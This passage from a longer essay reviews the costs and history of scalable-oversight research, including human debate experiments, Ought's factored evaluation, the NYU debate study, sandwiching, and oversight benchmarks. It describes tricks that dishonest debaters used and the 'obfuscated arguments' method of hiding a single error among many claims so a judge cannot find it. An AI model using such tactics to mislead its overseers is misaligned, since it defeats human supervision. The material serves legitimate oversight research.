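Prices in a later paper allow a rough estimate of what Stiennon and colleagues spent. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) uses Google Cloud's annotation price of $0.11 per 50 words to estimate that one human label costs about $0.67. At that price, the 64,832 comparisons would cost about $43,000. An estimate based on hourly pay is similar. At $15 an hour plus a one-third fee, 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands" can mean, would cost $40,000. The same paper quotes $32.77 an hour for a rented machine with eight GPUs, and at that rate the 320 GPU-days would cost about $31,000. Prices and hardware were different in 2020, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. By these estimates, the labels and one final training run would cost at least $70,000, before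 salaries, earlier attempts and the pretrained model itself.

A university could have run a smaller experiment. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised the accuracy of their reward model (the model that predicts people's choices) by only about 1.1 percentage points. Buying 8,000 comparisons instead of 64,000 would have lowered accuracy by roughly three points and cut the labeling bill to about $5,000. They also published their comparisons, so other researchers could train a reward model without paying for new ones. But anyone who used that reward model to train a new summarizer would still have had to pay people to evaluate the new summaries.

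Developers now use language models for much of this labeling and automatic checks for mathematics and code. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, for instance, uses human labels for only 15% of the examples, which lowers the estimated price to about $0.10 each.

### Training costs and testing costs

In the same papers, testing a model is much cheaper than training one. Ziegler and colleagues compared two summarization models by having three people judge a pair of summaries for each of 1,024 articles. That took 3,072 judgments, about a twentieth of the 60,000 they used to train one model. At $0.67 each, the test would cost about $2,100 and the training labels about $40,000.

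Training needs new labels when the model changes substantially, but a test result remains useful without them. If a test with 353 judges per group shows that debate helps people answer questions about a certain kind of text, a later model doesn't invalidate that finding, although it may not hold for the new model's arguments. A test also needs little computing, and none if people fill every role.

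Christiano's complaint in his 2015 essay and the remarks about expense in the OpenAI papers were mainly about training. They are good evidence that human feedback limited what researchers could train, but they don't show that anyone couldn't afford to test debate with human judges.

Testing whether debate still works after the debaters have learned to win requires training the debaters and then paying judges to assess them. If the judges' verdicts are also the training signal, the experiment needs thousands of judgments, each of which takes several minutes because the judge has to read the debate.

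### Which experiments a university could afford

In a proposal from another field, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) plans to test software that helps groups deliberate, with 750 participants across five conditions. Paying each participant $12 to $15 for an hour would cost $9,000 to $11,250. Computing and human facilitators bring the estimated total to between $11,000 and $15,000, which Zaghouani calls feasible for a standard research grant. The budget omits the platform's fee, which would add $3,000 to $3,750 if it were one third of participants' pay. This is one researcher's opinion about a study he hasn't run, and grants vary enormously between countries and fields, but it is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary project can afford.

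By that standard, a university could afford to test whether debate helps judges by ten percentage points. The judges would cost about $6,600, or about $20,000 if the researchers had to run the full study three times. In 2016, the simplest version of the study would have cost about $1,700 instead of $3,500, at the US minimum wage that Christiano and colleagues used and with the same fee. A student without a grant might have struggled to find even that, and a professor would have had to write a proposal and wait for ethics approval. Researchers in psychology and other fields that depend on paid participants routinely put up with these inconveniences.

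A single study able to detect a five-point improvement would cost about $27,000, more than Zaghouani's whole budget, and three full versions would cost about $82,000. Expert checking could make even the smaller study cost more than an ordinary grant would cover, especially in sandwiching, where the experts return at the end of every round. Cost could well have stopped a university group from running these experiments, or left it with samples too small to give a clear answer.

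Most academics could not train a large language model on fresh human feedback. A project on the scale of the 2020 summarization study would have used up several ordinary grants, and even a larger grant would not have supplied the pretrained model or the engineers. Almost anyone could afford to train agents on simple games and simulated robots, at about $60 a run, but those experiments revealed little about judges who can't tell whether an answer is right.

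## Experiments in which people played the AI

In 2019, language models couldn't argue a case in ordinary English, and researchers had tested debate between machines only on toy problems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play the AI debaters instead. Both worked at OpenAI, where Geoffrey Irving had come up with debate as a way of training AI systems. They reasoned that the judge is a person in either case, so researchers could learn how well people judge debates and which rules help them without waiting for better models. The experiment would involve no machine learning, so a psychologist could run it.

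Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy in a debate. This is harder to test than whether honest debaters usually win, because honest people might win against opponents who lie badly, whereas an AI system trained to win would learn to lie well if lying worked. The debaters therefore need practice before the judges' accuracy is good evidence of which strategy wins.

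### The search for a task

Irving and Askell listed nine properties they wanted in a task, and several of them cost money to meet. The researcher has to know the right answer, or nobody can score the judges. Each question needs a plausible wrong answer, and the debaters have to know more than the judge, who could otherwise ask a direct question. The experiment also needs enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance, which is hard to achieve when researchers want to compare many versions of the rules.

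Irving and Askell had already built one task that was cheap to run, because photographs are plentiful and the debaters need no expertise. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. One debater tells the truth and the other lies, and at the end each reveals a single pixel. The honest player won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell didn't trust the result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, while a machine might not.

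The realistic alternative was a debate between two experts, with a layperson as judge. Irving and Askell warned that suitable debaters might be "quite difficult or expensive" to find. They suggested spending more, since machine learning is well funded, counting knowledge of soccer or cricket as expertise, or making the experiments interesting enough to attract volunteers. They also expected to pay more than once, because changing the task might mean finding new debaters or retraining the old ones. Even well-paid experts might not be suitable, because most have practiced explaining their subject truthfully, not inventing a consistent false story about it.

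Researchers at OpenAI tried a few informal expert debates. In one, the question was whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters wrote a full transcript with very little input from a layperson, and the researchers then showed it to several other laypeople, who couldn't judge by tone of voice or hesitation. Even the layperson who had been present believed the dishonest debater. That layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who didn't know what the layperson was thinking, never corrected the mistake.

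In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout and again showed the finished transcript to other people. The subject was how fast quantum computers can solve a standard problem in logic. This time every judge identified the honest debater, but Irving and Askell warned against treating the transcript as real data. They had also stopped letting debaters take back moves, because an earlier debate that allowed this had taken many hours.

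Expert debates are expensive. As a rough estimate, two experts who each charge $100 an hour and spend three hours on a debate cost $600. If twenty judges read the transcript, that adds $30 to each judgment. But twenty verdicts on one debate are much weaker evidence than twenty verdicts on different debates, since a single missed point can mislead most of the judges, so a proper study would need at least dozens of debates.

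### Ought's experiments

Ought, a nonprofit, was already running experiments on a related idea, factored cognition. The experiments tested whether a group of people can do complex intellectual work if each of them sees only a small part of it. If so, people might be able to check an AI system's work in small pieces even when it is too complicated for anyone to check as a whole.

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Ought (2018) described the sessions as exploratory. Ought used the total of about 50 hours of participants' time to refine the software, strategies and questions, not to test whether the idea works.

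In March 2019, participants went from splitting a hard task into easier ones to splitting up the checking of somebody else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new game, in which a judge has to decide what a critic thinks of an album but can read no more than 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review, and one of them is trying to pass off a false answer as true. The judge can ask up to six questions. Both experts answer each question, and a different judge, who can also ask questions, decides which answer is honest.

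If every judge used all six questions, three levels of questioning would produce 258 questions (6 + 36 + 216). In an extreme case, one game still had no verdict after more than two months, 42 questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agree to explore only one branch. Debate also avoids exploring the whole tree. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

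According to Ought, by October 2019 more than 60 people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Its notice for contractors offered $25 an hour, so their pay was roughly $3,750 a week, or $195,000 over a full year. Few university projects could have paid that. But Ought was spending about $1 million a year in total, and much of the rest presumably went to the staff who designed the games and wrote the software.

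Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but the strategies players found tended to suit only the experiment's rules and music reviews. It concluded that a few employees would have to work out better ones. It was also writing a replacement for its web application, which it had built around the earlier design.

### Evaluating an argument one step at a time

Ought published a simpler experiment in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about it, knowing with at least 90% confidence which it was. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that undermined it.

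Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought classed a claim as true only if the combined estimate for every step was above a cutoff.

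| | Depth 0: claim alone | Depth 1: claim and quotations | Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Share of true claims that Ought's method accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy on all claims | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Accuracy rose with depth, as Ought had hoped, but the figures overstate how well the method worked. About half the claims were false, so calling every claim false would have scored about 51%. Ought chose the cutoffs and the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data, and judges disagreed so much about the same step that these choices greatly affected the results. The 69% comes from using, in effect, the most skeptical judge of each step. With the median judge and a cutoff of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 was only 55%.

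Some errors occurred because the quotations were so short. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature people in their twenties. The review makes this clear, but only through scattered details that would not fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

The 2,722 judgments produced only about 49 verdicts at each depth. Ought said that its results didn't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1. Detecting a difference between 65% and 69% with 80% power would take nearly 2,200 claims at each depth, if the two sets were independent. Each claim at depth 2 used about 32 judgments, so that condition alone would need almost 70,000. Using the same claims at both depths would reduce the number of claims needed, but experts would still have to build an argument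 for each one.

The experiment Ought actually ran was much cheaper. Its report gives no hours or pay, but if each judgment took five minutes at $25 an hour, all 2,722 would have cost about $5,700. With more money, Ought could have fixed some of the flaws, such as a pool of participants so small that many people judged several steps of the same argument, which could have influenced their answers. More funding would not have resolved the disagreement among judges, which Ought took as a sign that the task itself was unclear.

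### OpenAI's debates

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers first planned a conventional psychology experiment. Debaters would exchange short written statements, workers on Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts, and the researchers would compare the workers' accuracy with a baseline. They soon dropped this plan. The workers rushed, but debates still failed too often when the judges were clever, motivated people who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

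The team then set a stricter target, that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, even against the most deceptive debater available. Few debates are needed to show that a method misses this target. If judges were right 90% of the time, they would get three or more of five debates wrong less than 1% of the time, so a handful of bad results is enough to show researchers that the rules need revising. By contrast, detecting a ten-point improvement over a baseline takes hundreds of judgments.

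The questions were mostly short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list the tricks that dishonest debaters found and the rules that the team wrote to stop them. These are some of them:

| What a dishonest debater could do | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Debaters set out separate claims, and the next round deals with only one |
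| Make true claims that add up to a misleading case | The next round can be about which answer the claims support |
| Use a word in one sense early on and in another later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater who hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Return to the same question forever | Debaters pay part of their score to choose the next subject |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters' scores depend on the accuracy of their probabilities |

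Some of these changes required more people. Researchers can copy an AI model in the middle of a debate, but not a person, so a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds answered in the debater's place. The physics questions could also be ambiguous, so somebody outside the debate had to settle what they meant. With that person and a teammate on each side, a debate could involve six people instead of three.

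In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes offered $30 an hour for people to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months, or about $1,300 per debater. She also sought people to play the liars, at first without promising pay. The team recruited and screened judges through Mechanical Turk, and they had five minutes for the final round. At $15 an hour, that is $1.25 per judgment, so the debaters were a far bigger expense than the judges.

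Barnes and Christiano then ran into a problem that none of their rules solved, which they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. Nobody in the debate knows which. The debater can then defend each claim with two more built in a similar way, so the number of claims doubles each round while the number of errors stays at one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. The honest debater knows that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but a judge who checks one claim at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake.

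The judge can't reject every long argument, because some honest ones are long too. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Irving and others had already raised the general problem in theory. The human debates showed that a person can make such an argument in ordinary language, and that it can be hard to distinguish from an honest one. This useful result came from about a dozen people.

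### The New York University study

The clearest success came from New York University, where Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Twelve were undergraduates on the university debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had long studied legal argument. Pilots began in the fall of 2022, and the main data collection ran from February to August 2023.

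The debaters read a science fiction story and the judge didn't. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with an answer key. This avoids the expert problem that had worried Irving and Askell, since anyone who has just read the story is an expert on it. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers scored each judge with the formula

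Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Ending on 90% instead of 80% is worth 0.17 points if the judge is right, enough to justify three more rounds. The penalty stands in for the limited time of a real supervisor. Judges received an hourly wage whatever their score, and the researchers motivated them with a leaderboard.

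Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, where the adviser argued for the correct answer half the time. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so Michael and colleagues expect debate to work better with more skilled debaters.

The team added the consultancy comparison only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, so some of the difference could reflect practice or other changes over time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael noted that the result covers only one kind of task.

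The judges' score of 84% would have missed OpenAI's target. The New York group asked whether debate is better than a single unreliable adviser, while OpenAI's researchers asked whether honest debaters win almost every time. A university can publish a good answer to the first question without answering the second.

Many universities could afford a study like this, though it isn't cheap. Detecting a difference between 74% and 84% with 80% power takes about 257 judgments per group. Suppose each debater or consultant spends an hour reading and writing, each judge spends half an hour, and everyone earns $20 an hour. A debate then costs $50 and a consultancy $30, so the study costs about $20,600 before pilots and researchers' salaries. If the arguments already existed and each judgment cost $5, it would cost about $2,600. On these assumptions, using people as debaters makes the experiment about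 eight times as expensive.

### Why the programs ended

Lack of money did not end Ought's factored evaluation experiments. Ought says they ended in late 2019, and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 in January 2020, part of $3.8 million in donations that Ought announced after the film review experiment. The grant was for general support, so Ought could have spent it on more participants.

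Ought's staff gave their own explanation in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022. They said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the mechanism was bad or the task was too complicated to test it fairly. They said the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". They were explaining why they now preferred to build a product, so they had some reason to stress the drawbacks of the earlier work, but the January 2020 results fit this account well.

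Language models also made other work possible for Ought. In 2019 it had said that it relied on human participants mainly because machine learning wasn't yet good enough at open-ended reasoning. A year later it was building Elicit, a forecasting tool that it hoped to automate with language models. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) says that "human work is too expensive" in reference to making good reasoning abundant for everyone, not to the price of experiments.

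The difficulty at OpenAI was with the method. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for obfuscated arguments, and they thought their next ideas were probably better suited to theory or machine learning experiments than to experiments with people. By April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate, and Christiano had left to start his own research organization. OpenAI could presumably have paid for more debates of the same kind at $30 an hour, but they would mostly have confirmed a problem the researchers already understood.

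The New York study was completed as planned, and by then language models were starting to replace people as debaters. Michael and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy, possibly because the model wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as the debaters in a similar reading task.

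This history counts against the simplest version of the cost explanation. Ought and OpenAI both had money, and each ran human experiments for a year or more before choosing to do something else. Participants' wages were a modest part of Ought's spending, and the $1,300 needed to train a debater was trivial for OpenAI. Repeatedly redesigning the experiments was the larger expense, because it occupied skilled researchers and programmers for months at a time.

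A university group would have found that expense much harder to afford. It could have raised $20,000 for one well-designed study, but in 2019 nobody knew which design was worth running. Finding out required salaried staff, custom software and a pool of trained participants who were available every week. An academic applying for a grant would have had to promise results from a method that its best-funded users were still revising.

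## Missing datasets, and answer keys in place of experts

The New York debate study took its questions from QuALITY, a public dataset that includes the correct answers. In 2019 Ought's experts had to write their own claims about film reviews, and OpenAI's researchers worked with physics puzzles that were sometimes ambiguous. Machine learning researchers usually start from a shared dataset, which gives them a task, a way to score it and other people's results to beat. Perhaps academics neglected scalable oversight because it had no such dataset, and would have stayed away even if participants had cost nothing.

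This explanation overlaps with the cost explanation, since a dataset is largely human work that somebody has already paid for. The size of the overlap depends on how much of that work other researchers can reuse.

### Why researchers can't share feedback

In Arbital's copy of *Efficient feedback*, Christiano compares two ways to train a system that answers questions. The usual way is to train it to reproduce stored answers written by people. Any number of groups can use the same stored answers, but a good answer that differs from the stored one gets no credit. The system also learns to answer as a person would, even where it could do better. It won't learn to use stiff, formulaic wording when that is the clearest it can manage, or to admit ignorance about common-sense facts instead of guessing. Stored human dialogues also don't prepare it for users' reactions to its mistakes, because such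 reactions rarely come up between people.

The alternative, on-policy feedback, avoids all of these problems, but each group has to buy its own. Suppose ten groups each train a model and each needs 5,000 labels at $0.67. If they can all use labels on the same stored answers, one purchase of $3,350 is enough. If each group needs labels on its own model's answers, the total is $33,500, and if each model changes enough to need three rounds of labeling, the total is about $100,000.

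Christiano suggested training a second model to predict people's scores, which is what RLHF does. He thought comparisons between answers might work better than absolute scores, because researchers would have to keep adjusting the scores as the system improved. A predictor reduces the number of human judgments needed, but it still needs new ones as the system changes.

For training, cost and missing datasets are nearly the same obstacle, because no published set of ratings could have spared the next group the expense of collecting its own. An answer key for testing, however, can be reused in every later experiment, because the correct answer to a question stays the same whichever system argues about it.

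### What the questions have to be like

An oversight experiment needs questions that non-experts usually get wrong on their own. The model must have enough relevant knowledge to help, but it must also make mistakes, because participants would do best by copying a model that is always right. The questions also need established answers, or the researchers will have to pay experts to provide them.

It is hard to meet all of these conditions at once. If laypeople can't answer a question even with time and a search engine, only specialists can write the answer key, and specialists make mistakes and disagree. A question that a model can partly work out this year may also be trivial for next year's model.

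*QuALITY* avoids the need for specialists by limiting reading time. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), all at New York University, built it to test whether language models could understand long texts, not to study oversight. They hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write multiple-choice questions about articles and stories of up to 6,000 words. Five crowdworkers then tried each question with only 45 seconds' access to the text, enough to search for a keyword but not to read it. Three or five others read the whole text and answered without a time limit. Writers earned a bonus for each question that the untimed readers could answer and most of the timed ones couldn't.

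Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions, dropping those that the careful readers found ambiguous or couldn't agree on. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, about half of those kept, form a "hard" subset. The best model tested scored 55%, while a majority vote of three new readers scored 93.5%.

The paper describes the process as slow and expensive, at $9.10 per question including the discarded ones, or about $61,000 for the whole dataset. Writing cost only about $2.10 per question, and most of the rest must have gone to checking. The US National Science Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung and Apple supported the project, and later researchers paid none of its costs.

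GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, uses questions that require knowledge most people lack. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled non-experts got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. At that pace, paying non-experts $20 an hour to attempt every question once would take at least 224 hours and cost about $4,500. A proper check needs several non-expert attempts per question, plus experts. As with QuALITY, researchers who use the finished dataset don't have to repeat this work.

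| | QuALITY | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6,737, of which 3,360 are hard | 448, of which 198 are in the "Diamond" subset |
| What non-experts lack | Time to read the text | Scientific training |
| Non-expert accuracy | 48% with 45 seconds | 34% with web access |
| Accuracy of informed people | 93.5% | 65% |

The low expert score shows how hard it is to settle answers in advance. Even excluding cases the experts later recognized as flawed, they agreed with the key only 74% of the time. If a model disagrees with such a key, a researcher can't be sure the model is wrong. The Diamond subset contains only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so its answers are more reliable, but it has only 198 questions. Detecting a ten-point improvement usually takes more than 198 judgments per group, so a researcher would have to put the same questions to several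 judges, who may all fall for the same bad argument.

### Did the work wait for a dataset?

Researchers began using QuALITY for oversight experiments soon after it appeared. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2022 studies in which Parrish and others tested debate on reading-comprehension questions, generally without improving judges' accuracy. Bowman and colleagues used the dataset later that year, and the New York debate study followed in 2023. This timing is consistent with a missing dataset having held researchers back, but several of them had made QuALITY themselves, and capable language models were becoming available at the same time.

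Older datasets were usable but awkward. Pang and colleagues mention RACE, a 2017 collection with about 88,000 training questions on passages averaging 322 words. A researcher could have hidden the passage from the judge and let two people debate it. But a passage that short has only about 1,800 characters. Under the rules of the New York study, which let each debater quote 250 characters per turn, the judge would have seen most of the text within four rounds. NarrativeQA, from 2018, covers whole books and film scripts, but its answers are free text, which is harder to score than multiple choice.

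A group that wanted a better dataset could have commissioned one. An experiment doesn't need 6,737 questions, and at the same price per question, 500 would have cost about $4,600, less than the participants in a typical debate study. The researchers would also have had to spend time recruiting writers, building the website and giving feedback after each round. Paying for questions was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than working out how to get good ones. Pang and colleagues believed that their check with hurried readers was new, and Ought had struggled for years to find a suitable task.

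### Sandwiching without the experts

Bowman and colleagues made two changes that simplified Cotra's sandwiching design and saved a great deal of money. They used answer keys instead of experts, and they kept the model fixed, so participants could question it but not retrain it.

One of their tasks used QuALITY with a five-minute limit. The other used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams. Five hired participants worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, then 100 different questions without it. Participants earned at least $20 an hour. If each answer took five minutes, the 2,000 answers cost about $3,300 before the hiring company's charges.

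One participant in each group did far better without help than the others, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left both of them out because sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill. Including them would have raised the average for unaided people from 57% to about 63% on MMLU, and from 49% to 57% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases in which the model fails to help.

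| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 93.5% |

With the best prompting method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a second model rated highest. The vote gave more weight to more confident participants. Each task had only 100 questions, so the voting results have a sampling error of about seven or eight percentage points either way. The advantage over the model alone is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

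Participants learned to treat the assistant with some suspicion. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between so that an earlier mistake couldn't influence the model's later answers. They still accepted some confident falsehoods. The four voters reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the MMLU questions, but were right on only 81% of those.

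Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which taught them which strategies worked. Someone supervising a system on an unsolved problem has to decide without such feedback when a method is reliable enough to trust. Bowman and colleagues thought participants learned little about the subject matter from these answers because the questions were so varied. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

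The experiment showed that researchers could study sandwiching with existing datasets and very few participants. MMLU dates from 2020, so suitable questions for this design had been available for about two years. A university group could have afforded the participants, but it would also have needed a good chat model.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A good score against an answer key doesn't prove that anyone supervised the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations from this experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. An extended version of the paper includes results from a replication in which Bowman's team used a stronger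 model. The averages in the replication were 3.6 and 5.8 messages, and the odds fell by 15% per message. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on QuALITY in either experiment.

They suggest that MMLU participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting a single error. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of the others, their joint accuracy is

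k + (1 − k)m.

The published averages allow a rough check. Suppose people either know an answer or guess blindly among four options. Someone who scores 57.2% alone then knows about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57/4 ≈ 0.572. If the model is right on 57.2% of the rest, the formula gives

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756,

and the actual result was 75.4%. Simple deference is therefore enough to explain the whole gain on MMLU. The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, below the actual 77%, which leaves some room for useful checking. That fits the participants' reports that they verified the model's claims in the text.

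This calculation is crude because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, in which case deference would achieve less than the formula predicts. The message counts are also ambiguous, because people who checked the model carefully would probably send more messages on harder questions and still get more of them wrong. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference may explain some of the gain. In their experiments, two simple protocols brought no overall improvement.

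If they are right, the gain will disappear as models improve. People who defer to the model add something only on questions that they can answer correctly and the model can't, and there will be few of those once the model is strong enough. An expert who read the conversations might have noticed whether participants were testing the model's claims or just accepting them, but an answer key shows only whether the final choice was correct. The reanalysis was cheap, though, because Bowman's team had kept the transcripts. Other researchers can reuse old conversations to study how people behaved, but not to find out how people would respond to a new model.

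### A common test for oversight methods

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, complained that researchers had proposed many oversight protocols but had no systematic way to compare them. Researchers by then had plenty of questions with known answers, but no agreed measure. Debate experiments usually compared judges' accuracy under debate with their accuracy under consultancy. Sudhir and colleagues thought this a weak comparison, because a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is bound to mislead some judges.

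They also objected to using judge accuracy as a metric. If a model chose an answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would be right whenever the model was, without providing any oversight. On a sample of school math problems, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would be more than 90% accurate. A judge that deferred to the model on MMLU would also get credit for the model's correct answers.

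Their replacement, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI system does by telling the truth. The researcher runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the system argues for the true answer and in the other for a false one, and each time the researcher records how probable the judge finds the answer that the system defended. The score is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

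If the judge gives a truthful system 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both systems 1, so the score is 0, as it should be when lying works as well as honesty.

Sudhir and colleagues published free software for running such comparisons and tried it on 100 school math problems. A language model wrote plausible wrong answers, five AI systems (some with a calculator) argued, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged. They used a different scoring rule for the results, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities and ranges from −2 to 2.

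| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than no help. These scores mean that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% when working alone and 84% to 86% after a debate. The questions were evidently not very hard for this judge, so debate had little room to help. Consultancy did far worse than no help, apparently because the consultant could persuade the judge of false answers when the judge asked questions.

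The experiment was small, and Sudhir and colleagues presented it at a conference workshop as a demonstration. They had funding from Anthropic but still chose most of their models based on cost and available research credits. The metric also depends on an answer key and on a model that will argue for a falsehood when told to. A system that deceives without being told to might argue differently.

Researchers haven't agreed on a common test since then. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses its own comparison, in which nobody has to argue for an answer they think is false, and lists three differences from earlier experiments. Different questions about oversight may need different tests, but it is still hard to tell whether one group's protocol is better than another's.

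### Harder questions for stronger models

Jiang and colleagues also criticize the QuALITY design, arguing that hiding a text from the judge poorly imitates a gap in ability. A judge who hasn't read the story can still notice when a debater contradicts themselves, but a judge who doesn't understand the science may have no way to catch a sophisticated lie. Jiang and colleagues used expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept only those on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. Even with a free, fixed answer key, part of the reuse problem returns, because a different pair of models would disagree on different questions and researchers would have to find a new set.

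Test sets also become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found that the leading models' scores were nearly indistinguishable on 29. This was true of 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. Larger test sets and those put together by experts held up better. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

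Sandwiching becomes difficult when the model is right almost every time, because participants then have few errors to catch. A debate researcher can keep using an easy dataset by assigning one model to defend a wrong answer and hiding the text from the judge. QuALITY can therefore remain useful for debate long after it has become useless for an experiment like Bowman's. The drawback is that the judge sees errors the researcher assigned rather than errors the model would make on its own.

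One recent response is to build tests with known answers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI research. The researchers took experiment designs from published papers and had a language model plant a single flaw in a copy of each, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The median edit changes only 2% of the text. The judge has to pick the sounder design, and no expert has to mark the answers because the researchers already know which design was altered. Graduate students in computer science checked a sample, from which the researchers estimate that 86% of the 1,858 pairs are valid.

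The researchers had already removed pairs that a group of models found easy. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 still picked the original design in both orders of presentation on about 78% to 79% of the remaining pairs, when guessing would score 25%. A judge who was right about every valid pair and wrong about all the others would score 86%, so if the best models improve slightly, errors in the answer key may matter as much as their own.

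Researchers cannot create an answer key for some tasks. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses questions that have no trusted answer and ranks models by how well they do in adversarial exchanges. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) returns to Cotra's original arrangement, with non-experts guiding a model as it writes software requirements. An expert judges the results because there is no single correct document.

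## Crowdworkers as judges

Paying the debaters in the New York debate study cost several times as much as paying the judges, according to the estimate for that study. Researchers can avoid most of that expense by preparing the arguments in advance. Hired writers or a language model argue for each answer, and crowdworkers each read a few of the stored arguments and pick the answer they believe. Researchers don't have to find debaters who are free at the same time as the judge, and they pay for each argument only once because several judges can read it.

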